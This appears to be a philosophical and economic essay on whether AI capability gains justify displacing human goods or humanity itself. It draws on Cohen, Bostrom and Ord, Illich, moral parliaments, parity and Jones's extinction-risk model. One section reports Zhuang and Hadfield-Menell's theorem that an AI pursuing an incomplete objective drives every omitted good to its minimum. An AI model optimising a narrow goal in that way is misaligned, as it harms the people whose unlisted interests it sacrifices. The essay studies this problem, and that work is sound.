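He applies both kinds of valuing to humanity. Human beings have a certain form of value, which gives us one reason to preserve them, and we have another because "they are us". He would not remove all our faults, even if genetic changes could eliminate envy, because he suspects they are part of what makes us the particular creatures we cherish.

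Cohen does not say how large a gain must be to justify replacing something. Harry (2007), in *The Truth in Conservatism*, quotes him asking readers not to expect an answer. Cohen's clearest example involves a fine statue and a replacement that is "merely somewhat better". He accepts that a large enough gain can override the bias toward what already exists, and that we may then celebrate what we have made while mourning what we destroyed.

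One way to express this is to say that we should replace something worth V with something worth W only if

W − V > k,

where k is the extra gain needed to justify losing the original. Cohen tells us that k is above zero and that some gains exceed it. If k were a tenth of V, we should refuse a statue that was 5% better and accept one that was twice as good. Successionists claim that AI lives could be hundreds of times better than ours. A modest k would not stop them, and a k large enough to do so would be close to a ban on replacement, which Cohen does not propose.

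His principle can even support some capability gains. People are valuable things that already exist, and ageing destroys them. A treatment that kept an 80-year-old woman alive and healthy would preserve her, her marriage and perhaps the Welsh folk songs that only she remembers. Pugh and colleagues make a similar point about life extension, and add that many enhancements would improve human nature without replacing it.

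### The reversal tests

Pugh and colleagues also suspect that Cohen's conservatism may be an expression of status quo bias, an irrational preference for something because it is how things are now. Nick Bostrom and the philosopher Toby Ord had proposed a way to detect this bias in *The Reversal Test* (2006). It has three steps:

1. Take a quantity, such as average intelligence, that someone thinks it would be bad to increase.
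2. Ask whether it would also be bad to reduce it.
3. If so, ask why the present amount should be about the best one.

Anyone who cannot answer the last question should suspect they are biased. Bostrom and Ord allow that there may be good answers. The change could be risky or expensive, or evolution could already have brought the quantity close to its best level. Keeping options open may be another reason to wait.

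In Bostrom and Ord's double reversal test, a poison gets into the water supply and will slightly damage everyone's brain. Nobody can remove it, but a safe gene therapy would permanently raise intelligence by enough to cancel the damage. Most people would approve of the therapy. Years after everyone has had it, the poison is about to disappear, which will leave people cleverer than they were before the poisoning. If it seems absurd to poison the water again to prevent this, Bostrom and Ord say, there is a strong initial case for using the therapy even if there had never been any poison.

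Both tests apply to AI in medicine. In a country where AI handles 30% of primary care consultations, a critic might oppose raising the share to 50%, because patients would see less of doctors who know them. She might also oppose cutting it to 10%, because AI catches some illnesses that doctors miss. Bostrom and Ord would ask why 30% should be about right. She could answer that AI already does the routine work, and any increase would cut into conversations that patients value. That is a good answer, but it would be less convincing if she had defended 10% just as firmly when that was the share.

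In the double reversal, many doctors are about to retire, which would push AI's share up to 50%. The country trains enough new doctors to hold it at 30%, and the critic approves. Later, recruitment recovers by itself and AI's share is about to fall to 10%. If the critic would oppose dismissing doctors to keep it at 30%, even if the dismissals cost nothing, she has reason to think that 10% would be better than 30% today.

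The story can also be reversed. A fault takes some AI systems out of service, and hospitals install replacements to keep the share at 30%. When engineers repair the fault, the share will rise to 50% unless the hospitals switch the extra systems off. If the critic would leave them all running, she should reconsider her opposition to 50%. If she would switch the extra systems off, but would keep the extra doctors in the earlier story, then she prefers human doctors whatever the starting share, and status quo bias does not explain her attachment, whether or not it is right.

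### The experience machine surveys

Surveys about Robert Nozick's imaginary "experience machine" give some evidence of how strongly people favour the life they have. The machine, which Nozick described in 1974, could give you any experiences you liked while you floated in a tank and believed they were real. He thought most of us would refuse to plug in, which suggests that we care about more than how our lives feel from the inside.

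In *If You Like It, Does It Matter if It's Real?* (2010), the philosopher Felipe De Brigard reversed the choice. He asked students to imagine learning that they had been living in an experience machine by mistake and could now leave. Of those told nothing about their real lives, 46% chose to stay. So did 87% of those told that they were really prisoners in a maximum-security prison, and half of those told that they were multimillionaire artists in Monaco. If people cared most about contact with reality, far more of them should have chosen to leave.

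In *Nozick's Experience Machine Is Dead, Long Live the Experience Machine!* (2014), Dan Weijers found that 84% of participants refused to plug in when he gave them a scenario like Nozick's. He then tried to design a scenario in which neither option was the status quo. A stranger called Boris learns that he has spent half of the past ten years in a machine and half in reality, without noticing the switches. Whichever he now chooses, his life will be very different from before. When Weijers asked what would be best for Boris, leaving aside the effects on his family and friends, 55% chose the machine.

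The share of Weijers's participants who favoured reality fell from 84% to 45%. Status quo bias probably explains part of that fall, but Weijers also asked participants to choose for a stranger and ignore the stranger's relationships. Some of those who refused the first machine may have been thinking of their children. De Brigard's results are similarly ambiguous. A student who stays in the machine keeps the only friends and parents he remembers, even though they were never real. The surveys suggest that people are strongly attached to the lives they know, but the results cannot show whether that attachment is irrational.

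### Nebel's reply

Jacob Nebel argues in *Status Quo Bias, Rationality, and Conservatism about Value* (2015) that favouring the status quo is sometimes fully rational. On some theories, whether a preference is rational depends on the person's own attitudes, and Nebel thinks such theories cannot plausibly condemn the bias. A woman who would keep a mug if she had one, but would keep a bar of chocolate if she had that instead, need not be contradicting herself, because she may just want to keep what is hers. Other theories hold that some things deserve our preference whatever our attitudes. If G. A. Cohen is right that existing valuable things are among them, people who favour such things are responding to a real reason.

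Cohen's view is a good reply to Bostrom and Ord where it applies. Their tests concern whether a change would have bad consequences overall. Cohen can admit that a new pyramid would be better and still have a reason to keep the old one, so he does not need to explain why the old one is the best possible.

But Nebel's reason applies to particular things, while Bostrom and Ord's tests usually concern quantities. A man who has seen the same doctor for twenty years can cherish that relationship, but nobody cherishes the fact that AI handles 30% of consultations. A health minister who defended that figure would still have to answer Bostrom and Ord. Nebel's reply therefore supports many attachments to people, places and works of art, but gives much less support for keeping present levels of intelligence, lifespan or automation.

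Nebel (2021), in *Conservatisms about the Valuable*, finds problems with Cohen's principle itself. He points out that a pleasant sensation is valuable for its own sake, yet we have no reason to prolong it if we could have a better one. He also imagines that All Souls College, one of Cohen's favourite examples, admits undergraduates, hosts children's parties and becomes a Christian rock label. If the college could reverse these changes the next day, Cohen would surely want it to. But if the changed college still has some value, Cohen's principle gives a reason to keep it as it is and none to restore the old one.

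The same problem would arise after an AI succession. Cohen's principle would give us a reason to keep human civilisation beforehand, but once valuable AI successors had taken over, it would give a reason to keep theirs. If a few surviving humans wanted to take back their old role, the principle would count against their doing so.

Samuel Scheffler's version avoids some of these difficulties by making the reason to preserve a thing depend on our valuing it. He thinks that valuing a thing requires attachment to it, and that we can become attached only to things we know. We can therefore value our friends and cities in a way we cannot yet value AI successors. But a generation that grew up with AIs and loved them would have the same kind of reason to keep them, and the argument would give no reason to preserve a craft that nobody still loved.

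Nebel's own proposal covers valuable beings for whom things can go well or badly, and it is based on our concern for their good. It explains very well why nobody should kill a happy person to make room for a happier AI. It explains less well why we should preserve a craft or a building, which has no good of its own. It also doesn't clearly count against Shiller's gradual replacement, which cuts no existing life short. Someone who objects to gradual replacement on conservative grounds would have to value humanity itself, as Cohen did, and think it worth keeping even after everyone now alive has died.

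## The case for caution about options that crowd out other goods

Cohen's principle protects particular things, such as one pyramid or one college. A different kind of caution concerns how much else an option would displace. Someone with this concern can welcome large capability gains and accept that some attachments will lose out. They ask only that an option displacing many kinds of good meet a higher standard than one displacing few. No single author defends the whole view. Its parts come from a critic of industrial society, several philosophers and two computer scientists, who might well disagree about what to do.

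### Four features that raise the standard

An option needs a stronger justification the more it has these features:

- It displaces many kinds of good, such as friendship, skilled work and self-government.
- Nothing else could do for people what the displaced goods did.
- People could not go back if they came to regret it.
- Individuals could not opt out while others went ahead.

Suppose a man practises Spanish with an AI program instead of a tutor. He misses some good conversation, but he can hire the tutor again next month, and nobody else has to give up their tutor. Now suppose a country lets AI systems run its courts, schools and hospitals, and closes the colleges that trained judges, teachers and doctors. Someone who wanted a human judge could not have one, and after forty years hardly anybody would know how to do the job. The country might still be right to do this, but its citizens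 should want much better evidence before making the change than the man needs before switching to the program.

In *Artificial Intelligence, Humanistic Ethics* (2022), the philosopher John Tasioulas says that living well consists largely of taking an active part in valuable pursuits, and that work is one of the main ways people do so. Whether the benefits of automation could make up for widespread job losses therefore depends partly on whether art, friendship, play or religion could replace the fulfilment people get from work. If they could not, a basic income would hardly be enough, because people receive it passively.

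Tasioulas also shows why it is a mistake to count displaced tasks instead of displaced goods. Patients may not mind whether a doctor or a machine finds their cancer, as long as the diagnosis is accurate. But when a machine sentences a criminal, no fellow citizen takes responsibility for the sentence, and that is a loss even if the sentence is less biased than a judge's would have been. AI could therefore displace more of what matters by taking over sentencing alone than by taking over thousands of tasks like reading scans.

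The case for holding options that displace other goods to a higher standard depends on how much we do not know, both about what matters and about what will happen. If we had listed every loss and knew how large each one was, we could subtract each amount, such as 30 units for the loss of human judges, and see whether any benefit remained. A sceptic could then fairly object that demanding a higher standard as well would count the same losses twice.

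### Radical monopoly

In *Tools for Conviviality*, the social critic Ivan Illich describes how people can lose the chance to opt out without anyone forbidding anything. With an ordinary monopoly, Coca-Cola might dominate the soft-drink market in Nicaragua, but a thirsty person there could still drink water or beer. Illich uses the term "radical monopoly" for cases where one type of product takes exclusive control over meeting a pressing need and shuts out what people used to do for themselves.

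Illich's main example is the car. Cars let people travel further, so cities build highways for them. The highways take up land and cut neighbourhoods apart, which leaves the places people need to reach further away or across a busy road, so walking is no longer a good way to get around. Illich says cars had practically ruled out travelling on foot or by bicycle in Los Angeles. He thought it made no difference whether people drove Fords or Chevrolets, and that fast public buses would have much the same effect even if they caused no pollution.

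Families in Thailand had travelled by canal in their own rice boats before the government filled in major canals to build roads. Illich accepts the economists' claim that buses and trucks moved more money through the economy. He objects that most Thais lost the independence their boats had given them, a loss the economists' figures did not include.

Each step towards a radical monopoly can be reasonable for the person who takes it, and Illich says people usually discover the monopoly too late. One driver adds very little to the traffic and feels free at the wheel, so many people who dislike what cars have done to their city keep driving. By the time they see the overall effect, the roads have been built and few people can imagine managing without cars.

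Something similar could happen with AI. If most tenants and job applicants had AI systems negotiate for them, landlords and employers might stop reading letters that people wrote themselves. Such letters would still be allowed, but anyone who needed a flat would have to use an AI system too.

Illich is a much less reliable guide to the benefits of technology. He wrote that feeding the hungry would guarantee more starvation by 1985, and he was wrong. He also wanted a political consensus against economic growth, which goes far beyond asking for a higher standard. His account of cars identifies a real drawback but does not show that cities should have refused them. Cars also take people to hospital and let them visit relatives they would otherwise rarely see.

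Some options call for special caution because they make the alternatives impractical. Displacement alone is not enough reason, since every choice displaces something. A woman who takes up the violin has less time for sailing, but the boats and the sailing club are still there if she wants to go back. Cars, by contrast, changed cities so that walking was no longer practical, even for people who had never wanted a car.

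The difference is one of degree, and some radical monopolies are well worth having. Piped water replaced wells and water carriers, and most city dwellers today could not find safe water for themselves. Hardly anyone wants to go back, because the gain in health was enormous and people could meet their neighbours elsewhere. A sensible standard has to allow piped water. Illich does not supply a standard, because he says nobody can define an intolerable monopoly in advance and people have to decide together what they will not allow.

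### The moral parliament

Almost every moral view approves of piped water, but people disagree far more about AI that would take over care, work or government, and few of us can be certain whose view is right. Bostrom (2009), in *Moral uncertainty*, suggests imagining a parliament to which each moral theory sends delegates in proportion to how probable you think it is. The delegates bargain and then vote, and you do what the parliament decides.

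Bostrom adds a trick to stop a narrow majority from ignoring everyone else. The delegates believe that each option's chance of winning equals its share of the vote, although the option with the most votes always wins. This belief gives even a large bloc a reason to bargain with a small one.

Newberry and Ord (2021) illustrate this in *The Parliamentary Approach to Moral Uncertainty* with Kira, who is choosing between pork pie, linguine with clams and lentil curry. She thinks it 40% likely that only human welfare matters, in which case she should order the pie, her favourite. She gives 30% to a view that also counts pigs but not clams, 10% to one that counts all animals, and 20% to a strict ban on eating pork. She would order the pie if she followed her most probable theory, and the linguine if she chose the dish most likely to be permissible. Her parliament would probably settle on the curry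 because, although few delegates like it best, none strongly objects to it.

Newberry and Ord do not discuss options that crowd out other goods, but their method can be applied to them. Suppose someone gives 40% of her confidence to a theory on which health matters most, and 60% to theories that care more about relationships, skill or self-government. Her country can hand all medical care to AI, keep AI out of medicine, or use AI for research and diagnosis while people go on treating patients. Each group scores the options by its own standards:

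| Option | 40 health delegates | 60 other delegates |
|---|---|---|
| Hand all care to AI | 10 | 0 |
| Keep AI out | 0 | 10 |
| Use both | 8 | 7 |

If every delegate voted for their favourite, the health delegates would expect 0.4 × 10 = 4 and the others 0.6 × 10 = 6. Using both gives them 8 and 7 respectively, so all the delegates gain by agreeing on it, and they can do so without deciding how many years of life are worth one friendship.

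Now suppose AI clinics are so cheap that the human ones close. The compromise of using both cannot last, so the 60 delegates vote to keep AI out. A parliament would often resist options that crowd out many kinds of good, because such options unite delegates who otherwise agree on little and remove the arrangements they could all have accepted.

But the result depends on how many delegates object, not on how many theories they represent. If she had given 60% of her confidence to the health theory, the parliament would have handed all care to AI. The parliament doesn't simply favour the status quo either, since it would also have rejected a ban on medical AI as long as using both was possible. Bostrom says the model allows bold and unconventional strategies that do not infringe too much on what other major theories consider central. That standard would easily allow a new cancer drug but not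 the replacement of humanity with AI.

The main rival method multiplies each theory's score for an option by the probability of the theory and adds up the results. A successionist theory that you thought only 1% likely could decide the result, because on that theory 10<sup>38</sup> lives are at stake. In a parliament of a hundred delegates, it would have one. Newberry and Ord count this resistance to extreme claims as an advantage. A successionist could fairly reply that one delegate is too few if the stakes might be that large.

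The parliament's votes can also be inconsistent. With three equally probable theories, two thirds of the delegates may prefer A to B, two thirds B to C, and two thirds C to A. Newberry and Ord admit that a parliament that decides issues one at a time may make a series of choices worse, according to every theory, than another available series. This matters if a society hands over its roles to AI one by one, since it might approve each step without ever voting on the whole. Considering all the decisions together would avoid the problem, but nobody could work out the answer. *A Bargaining-Theoretic Approach to Moral Uncertainty* (Greaves and Cotton-Barratt, 2024) develops the idea of a moral parliament using formal bargaining theory.

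### What an incomplete goal leaves out

Delegates can only defend goods that somebody has thought of. In *Consequences of Misaligned AI*, Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell (2021) prove what can happen when a machine pursues an incomplete list of what people care about.

In their model, a state of the world s has L attributes, and people want more of each. U(s) is how good the state is for people. A state is possible only if C(s) ≤ 0. C rises with every attribute, so once C(s) reaches 0, increasing one attribute requires reducing another. Each attribute i also has a lowest possible level, b<sub>i</sub>. The machine's goal P depends on only J of the attributes, where J is less than L, and the machine raises P as far as it can.

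Their first result is that if the world settles into a final state, every omitted attribute will be at its lowest possible level. If one were any higher, the machine could reduce it slightly and use what it saved to increase an attribute on its list.

Their main theorem concerns how bad this can be. Suppose that for every number u, the set of states with

C(s) ≤ 0 and U(s) ≥ u

is compact. Loosely, this means that if you push the world far enough in any direction, it becomes either impossible or bad. Then for any u, however low, any continuous goal P that rises with each attribute on its list, and any omitted attribute k, there is a number B such that

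if b<sub>k</sub> < B, then U ends up at u or below as P approaches its highest possible value.

If a machine pursues an incomplete goal to the end, there is no limit to how badly off people become, provided that something the goal leaves out can fall far enough. Conversely, if the set is not compact for some u, the machine can pursue at least one incomplete goal without this guaranteed loss.

Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell use the example of a website that recommends content. Its designers care about advertising revenue, the quality of engagement, diversity and community well-being. Utility is the sum of the four, and their squares can add up to at most 100. The best result is 5 of each, for a total of 20. A system that maximised only revenue and engagement would reach about 7.1 of each and none of the other two, for a total of about 14.1. Revenue and engagement combined would have risen from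 10 to about 14.1, so managers who looked only at those two would think things were going well.

The loss in this example is limited because diversity and well-being stop at zero. According to a reviewer's summary of the theorem in *Consequences of Misaligned AI* (NeurIPS 2020), an optimal agent will do arbitrarily badly if arbitrarily bad states exist. Human goods may not always allow such states. Having no friends is terrible, for example, but someone with no friends has none left to lose.

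The argument also assumes that the goods compete for the same resources, as work and friendship compete for time, whereas a pill that improves memory may take nothing from friendship. It assumes too that the machine pursues a fixed goal indefinitely, while real companies change course when customers complain. NeurIPS reports that concern arose during the review about how far the results apply to current real-world settings.

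The model also assumes a fixed limit on what is possible, although people want advanced AI partly because it could raise that limit. If the squares in the website example could add up to 400, the same neglectful system would reach about 14.1 of each listed good. The total of 28.3 would be higher than the original 20, despite the complete loss of diversity and well-being, but lower than the 40 possible with all four goods on the list. Growth can therefore make up for lost goods when value is a simple sum. It would not bring them back, because the system would still put every extra resource into the goods on its list.

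Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell suggest some remedies. The machine could leave omitted attributes as they are, though that is difficult when nobody has a full list of them. People could also keep revising the machine's goal to cover what they currently care about most. Revising it this way guarantees improvement if the machine wastes nothing and changes the world slowly enough for people to react. Other researchers discuss making systems optimise less hard, and *Consequentialist Objectives and Catastrophe* (2026) cites Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell's paper among work on that approach.

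### One flaw in a good future

Growth could not compensate for a missing good if the value of a future depended on having enough of every good. William MacAskill and Fin Moorhouse think something like this is true, and in *Better Futures* (2025) they suggest treating the value of the future as a product of many factors. Suppose there are ten factors, each scored between 0 and 1. If nine scored 1 and one scored 0.1, the average would be 0.91, but the product would be only 0.1. Even ten scores of 0.9 would give a product of about 0.35.

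"No Easy Eutopia" describes a "common-sense utopia" in which a hundred billion happy people live more or less as they like, without war or environmental destruction. A single mistake might still lose most of the value such a future could have had. Its people might own huge numbers of digital minds and treat them much worse than they should. Or they might give these minds full voting rights, and the minds would soon outnumber people and control how society was run. If human values have some special importance, that could lose almost everything worthwhile. People might also fill the world with machines in a constant state of bliss, which would be a disaster if a good life requires friendship and understanding.

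MacAskill and Moorhouse define value by asking which gambles would be worth hoping for. If the best future is more than twice as good as common-sense utopia, a 50-50 gamble between the best future and human extinction is better than a guaranteed common-sense utopia. They accept that this is not intuitively obvious, and add that it does not mean anyone should take such a gamble. Many people will think this implication counts against their view. The product model is also open to doubt, because a future without great music might be only slightly worse than one with it.

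The argument does not particularly favour human attachments either. If total well-being is what matters, those attachments could lead us to keep a small human society on Earth and leave the galaxies empty, which could be the single mistake that loses most of the value. The argument instead supports not committing ourselves too early. MacAskill hopes for "viatopia", a state in which many moral views can flourish, many futures remain possible and people make major decisions after careful reflection.

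### When waiting is worth the cost

Keeping a choice open until you know more has what economists call option value. Suppose adopting a new technology now will bring a gain of 10 with probability 0.6 and a loss of 12 otherwise. On average it is worth

0.6 × 10 − 0.4 × 12 = 1.2.

The expected value of 1.2 is positive, so adopting the technology now is better than never adopting it. But suppose that waiting would show whether the technology would be beneficial, and would reduce any gain by d. You would then adopt it only if it would be beneficial, so waiting is worth 0.6(10 − d), which is more than 1.2 whenever d is below 8. It can therefore be worth giving up nearly 80% of the gain to avoid the risk of the loss.

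The result depends heavily on the choice being irreversible. If you could undo a bad choice, reducing the loss from 12 to 3, adopting now would be worth 4.8, and waiting would be better only if d were below 2.

The case for waiting also depends on learning something. If waiting taught you nothing, you would face the same gamble later with a smaller prize. If d is 1, waiting is better when it has more than a one in eight chance of revealing the answer. If d is 4, the chance has to be more than one in three. Anyone who proposes a delay should therefore say what they expect to find out and how.

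A small trial could fail to show whether a technology crowds out other goods, because a radical monopoly may appear only when nearly everyone has adopted the technology. A town with ten cars, for example, is still pleasant for pedestrians. Suppose one town let AI decide minor court cases for five years while the rest of the country kept human judges. The trial would show how accurate the AI was and how defendants felt about it, but it would show less about crowding out.

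Delay can also crowd out other goods. In medicine, it can mean that patients die before a cure arrives and that discoveries are not made in time. Those patients cannot recover or replace the years they lose, and most of them had no chance to opt out of the delay. Anyone who holds a new technology to a higher standard should therefore hold delay to the same standard, much as people must justify keeping things as they are under the reversal test. This is a good reason to consider technologies separately where possible. A country could approve AI-designed cancer drugs quickly and still take decades to decide whether AI should run its courts.

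Waiting also requires some control over what others do. If rival companies or countries will adopt the technology anyway, a cautious one may lose its benefits during the delay and still keep very little choice. This is one reason people in the AI industry have called for coordination. In September 2026 Dario Amodei, who leads the AI company Anthropic, published the essay *We Must Pace the Frontier*. According to the news agency ANI, he proposed outside evaluators embedded in AI companies, industry-wide coordination on the pace of progress, and global cooperation. Sam Altman of OpenAI agreed that the frontier needs pacing and promised to match Anthropic's commitment on evaluators.

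Option value is some reason to take these steps, because they could give people more time to learn. But none of them holds AI to a higher standard on the grounds that it might displace friendship, skilled work or other human goods. MacAskill's argument is closer to the one here, since his ways to keep humanity's options open include slowing a rapid, AI-driven acceleration of AI progress.

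## Whether capability and human goods can be measured against each other

The option-value example compared a gain of 10 with a loss of 12, which is easy when both are sums of money. It is much less clear whether ten extra years of health and a thirty-year friendship can be measured on one scale. If they can, whether one outweighs the other depends heavily on the shape of that scale. Otherwise, we need to know how anyone could choose sensibly between them.

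### Goods without a common unit

Two goods are incommensurable when no common unit measures both in the respect that matters to the choice. In *Hard Choices*, the philosopher Ruth Chang (2017) illustrates this with children and beach holidays. If one unit measured what each adds to a good life, a parent might find that one child was worth twenty holidays in the Maldives and another only ten. Losing a child would then differ from missing a trip only in degree. Philosophers such as Elizabeth Anderson and Martha Nussbaum have argued that some goods have a special status and do not belong on the same scale as commodities.

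Chang thinks goods can be incommensurable even when they are very similar. Apple pie can be better with whipped cream than without it, but it is hard to believe that the cream adds exactly 1.43 units of pleasure. A lifetime's achievement also adds more to someone's well-being than a slice of pie, although no unit measures both. Similarly, a cure for childhood leukaemia is worth more than a village quiz night, even if nobody can put a figure on either.

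Love has no price, but it does not follow that love must never give way. Parents who would never put a price on their daughter still take jobs that leave them fewer evenings with her, and they are not being inconsistent.

### Small improvements and parity

Suppose Maria can stay in her home town near her two sisters, or move abroad for a treatment that would give her a far better memory and ten more healthy years. Neither life seems better to her overall, but they don't seem equally good either. If they were equally good, adding one more month of health to the treatment would make moving the better choice, and Maria does not think it would.

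Chang calls this reasoning the Small Improvement Argument:

1. A is neither better nor worse than B.
2. A+, a slightly improved version of A, is better than A.
3. A+ is not better than B.
4. So A and B are not equally good, because anything better than A would then be better than B as well.

Each step has to compare the options in the same respect, which for Maria is how good her life would be overall.

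Chang offers cases where ignorance is not the problem, in response to the objection that Maria just doesn't know which life is better. You are the authority on whether lemon sorbet or apple pie tastes better to you right now. You might judge that neither does, and still think so after somebody adds cream to the pie. Her more serious example is a patient choosing between a week of severe pain and a year of moderate headaches.

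This shows that some choices are hard for reasons other than ignorance, but not that Maria's is one of them. She has never had a radically better memory, and she can't ask many people who have. The less anyone knows about life after a large enhancement, the more likely it is that ignorance explains why the choice seems hard.

Other philosophers, including John Broome, think "better" is vague in such cases, as "bald" is for a man with thinning hair. Chang replies that it is always acceptable to settle a vague case arbitrarily, whereas it matters how we settle a hard choice. Her 2025 workshop draft, *Aligning AI with Human Values*, gives the example of deciding whether a child should go into foster care, which nobody should settle by tossing a coin. This example does not rule out vagueness, because tossing a coin might be wrong for showing a lack of respect for the child, even if there is no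 precise fact about which home is better.

Chang's own explanation is that A and B are "on a par", a fourth relation besides better, worse and equal. In Cherwell's interview *Ruth Chang* (2026), she says the usual three may be enough for lengths and weights but not for values. Options on a par differ greatly in kind, and each is better in some respects, but they are in the same neighbourhood of value overall.

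Someone could accept all this and conclude that Maria's two lives cannot be compared at all. Chang (2002), in *The possibility of parity*, uses a Chaining Argument against that conclusion. In Maria's case, we would imagine making the treatment slightly worse, step by step, until it offered only one extra day of health. Staying near her sisters would then clearly be better, so those options can be compared. It seems unlikely that any one small change made comparison possible, so the original options must be comparable too. A critic could object that this kind of reasoning is unreliable, because it also seems to prove that one grain of sand is a heap.

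### What parity means for the choice

If the two lives are on a par, Maria makes no mistake whichever she chooses, so reason doesn't require her to take the treatment or to refuse it. But a large enough improvement to one life could make it better than the other. For example, moving might be better if the treatment offered two hundred healthy years and her sisters could have it too.

A series of such choices can leave people worse off even if each choice is reasonable when it is made. Suppose a town has an excellent clinic run by doctors and nurses. The council judges an AI clinic to be on a par with it and switches. Ten years later, the council judges the AI clinic to be on a par with a human clinic that has fewer staff, and switches back. The town now has a worse clinic than it started with. Councillors could avoid this by remembering what they gave up, though that becomes harder as decades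 pass.

Chang thinks people can respond to parity by committing to an option or by drifting into it. Her 2025 draft gives the example of a woman who could marry Tom, Dick or Harry, who are on a par for her. By committing to a life with Harry, she can make it true that he is best for her. If she had drifted into marrying him, he would still be only on a par with the others.

On this view, part of the reason to keep an attachment comes from having committed to it. Maria might have had no decisive reason to stay when she was twenty but have one at fifty, after organising her life around her sisters. The view does not favour attachments in general, though, because committing himself to physics may give a man a stronger reason to enhance his mind.

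Chang also applies the idea to AI. In her example, a hiring system rates Arun as more productive, Bing as more creative, and the two as on a par for the job. The system should then hand the decision to the hiring committee. Even a perfect forecast of the committee's commitment could not replace its decision, because only an actual commitment adds value to one of the candidates. If Chang is right, an AI that could predict our commitments perfectly still could not choose for us between longer lives and existing communities when the two were on a par.

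This depends on Chang's disputed claim that an act of will can create a reason. Someone who thinks all the reasons come from the options themselves might be happy to let an accurate machine choose. Goodman (2021) argues from parity that there are hard choices AI cannot and should not resolve. Chang would rather redesign AI to recognise such choices. She is leading a publicly funded project on the problem, according to Oxford's Faculty of Law (*The Parity Model*).

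### How the shape of a scale decides the matter

Suppose, however, that a common scale does exist. Let K stand for capability, which includes health, knowledge and productive power, and H for human goods such as friendship, skilled work and self-government. Both equal 1 today. A standard formula for their combined value is

V = (½K<sup>ρ</sup> + ½H<sup>ρ</sup>)<sup>1/ρ</sup>.

The parameter ρ measures how well capability and human goods can replace each other. At ρ = 1 they are perfect substitutes, and replacement gets harder as ρ falls.

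As an illustration, suppose AI raises K to 100 and halves H. V starts at 1, and then:

- if ρ = 0.5, V rises to about 28.7;
- as ρ approaches 0, V approaches about 7.1;
- if ρ = −1, V falls to about 0.995.

So the same change can make the world nearly thirty times better or slightly worse. In the last case, no gain in capability makes up for halving the human goods. Even if K were a million instead of 100, V would get closer to 1 without reaching it.

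Compensation can shift abruptly from easy to impossible. This table shows the level of K needed to return V to 1 after various losses of H.

| Loss of human goods | ρ = 0.5 | ρ near 0 | ρ = −1 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10% | 1.11 | 1.11 | 1.13 |
| 40% | 1.50 | 1.67 | 3 |
| 49% | 1.65 | 1.96 | 25.5 |
| 50% | 1.67 | 2 | impossible |
| 100% | 4 | impossible | impossible |

If ρ = 0.5, quadrupling capability would make up for losing every friendship, every craft and all self-government, which is hard to believe. If ρ = −1, tripling capability would make up for losing 40% of these goods, but no gain in capability would make up for losing 50%. There is no obvious reason why the limit should be at 50%.

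The top row shows why we can learn little about ρ from everyday behaviour. We could try to estimate people's values from choices such as giving up some time with friends for a better job, but for small losses all three versions of the formula give almost the same answer. Their answers differ for very large changes, which hardly anyone has experienced.

A low ρ does not favour attachments as such. With ρ = −1, no amount of friendship would make up for halving capability either. Health and productive power are broadly useful, as supporters of capability gains emphasise, and this is one reason to expect people to miss them badly.

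### What environmental economists found

Economists have had a similar argument about climate change. In *An Even Sterner Review*, Sterner and Persson (2008) objected that the usual climate models assumed perfect substitution, meaning that a dollar's worth of extra goods could offset a dollar's worth of any damage to nature. If people in 2200 will be several times richer, such models imply that their extra wealth will easily make up for the loss of some clean water and wildlife.

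Sterner and Persson think food shows what is wrong with this. Agriculture was said to produce about 24% of world output. Losing 1% of agriculture might therefore cost 0.24% of world output, but losing half would cost far more than 12%, because the price of the remaining food would soar. Domestic servants are a milder example. Average incomes have risen enormously over the past century or two, but the number of people who employ maids has not, because maids' wages have risen about as fast.

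They added a hard-to-replace environmental good to DICE, a well-known climate model, with substitution equivalent to ρ = −1. Under a high discount rate, which gives future harms little weight, the original approach let carbon dioxide pass 600 parts per million by the end of the century. With limited substitution and the same discount rate, the best policy kept it at about 450. When they made substitution easier, equivalent to ρ = 0, the effect almost vanished.

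Likewise, if AI makes most things cheap while the hours people can give one another stay fixed, today's price for an hour of human company will understate its later value. In the example with K at 100 and H at one half, a little extra H is worth 40,000 times as much as the same amount of K if ρ = −1, and still about 14 times as much if ρ = 0.5.

But the result also depends heavily on the weights. Sterner and Persson assumed that people get 10% of their utility from environmental goods, not 50%. If human goods had a weight of 10% in the formula above, with ρ still at −1, a 12.5% rise in capability would make up for halving them. No rise in capability would make up for a loss of 90% or more. Someone who argues that human goods are hard to replace therefore also has to say how large a part of life they are.

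Sterner and Persson admit that it is hard to estimate how replaceable nature is, and add that an average would mislead because the goods that are hardest to replace come to dominate as they grow scarce. Human goods vary just as much in how replaceable they are. A good AI tutor might replace most of what a student gets from a mediocre teacher, but it is hard to think of anything that would replace the trust of one's own child.

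### How much risk a richer future is worth

Advanced AI might also kill everyone, which raises a similar problem about scale. In *The A.I. Dilemma*, the economist Charles Jones (2023) asks what risk of extinction would be worth accepting for much faster growth. He starts from the value Americans appear to place on a year of life, about $250,000. Annual consumption per person is about $40,000, so a year of life is worth roughly six times a year's consumption.

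Whether capability gains can outweigh human-centred attachments depends on how quickly extra consumption loses its value, which economists measure with the coefficient of risk aversion, γ. If γ = 1, utility is logarithmic, and each doubling of consumption adds the same amount of utility however rich people already are. If γ is 2 or more, utility has an upper limit, however much people consume.

A one-step example, simpler than Jones's own models, shows the difference. Set present consumption at 1 and the value of present life at 6. The value of life at consumption c is then 6 + ln c if γ = 1, and 7 − 1/c if γ = 2. The largest acceptable chance of losing everything is

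p = 1 − 6 ÷ (value of life after the gain).

For a tenfold gain in consumption, p is about 28% with logarithmic utility and 13% with γ = 2. For a thousandfold gain, the figures are about 54% and 14%. The figure barely rises with γ = 2 because people are already six sevenths of the way to the ceiling on utility, so getting richer adds little.

Jones first supposes that AI raises growth to 10% a year and carries a 1% risk of extinction for each year people use it. With logarithmic utility, it is best to run the AI for 40 years, by which time consumption has risen 55-fold and the total risk of extinction is about one in three. With γ = 2, it is best to stop after four and a half years, when consumption is 57% higher and the total risk is 4%. If the yearly risk is 2%, it is best not to start in either case. Jones says he made up these risk figures to illustrate the trade-off.

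In his second model, the risk occurs only once, at the start. Without AI, consumption grows at 2% a year and people die at a rate of 1% a year, which gives a life expectancy of 100 years. The table shows the highest risk worth taking.

| Risk aversion | 10% growth | 10% growth, death rate halved | Infinite consumption | Infinite consumption, death rate halved |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1.01 | 35% | 57% | 93% | 95% |
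| 2 | 4.9% | 29% | 7.1% | 30% |
| 3 | 1.9% | 26.5% | 2.6% | 27% |

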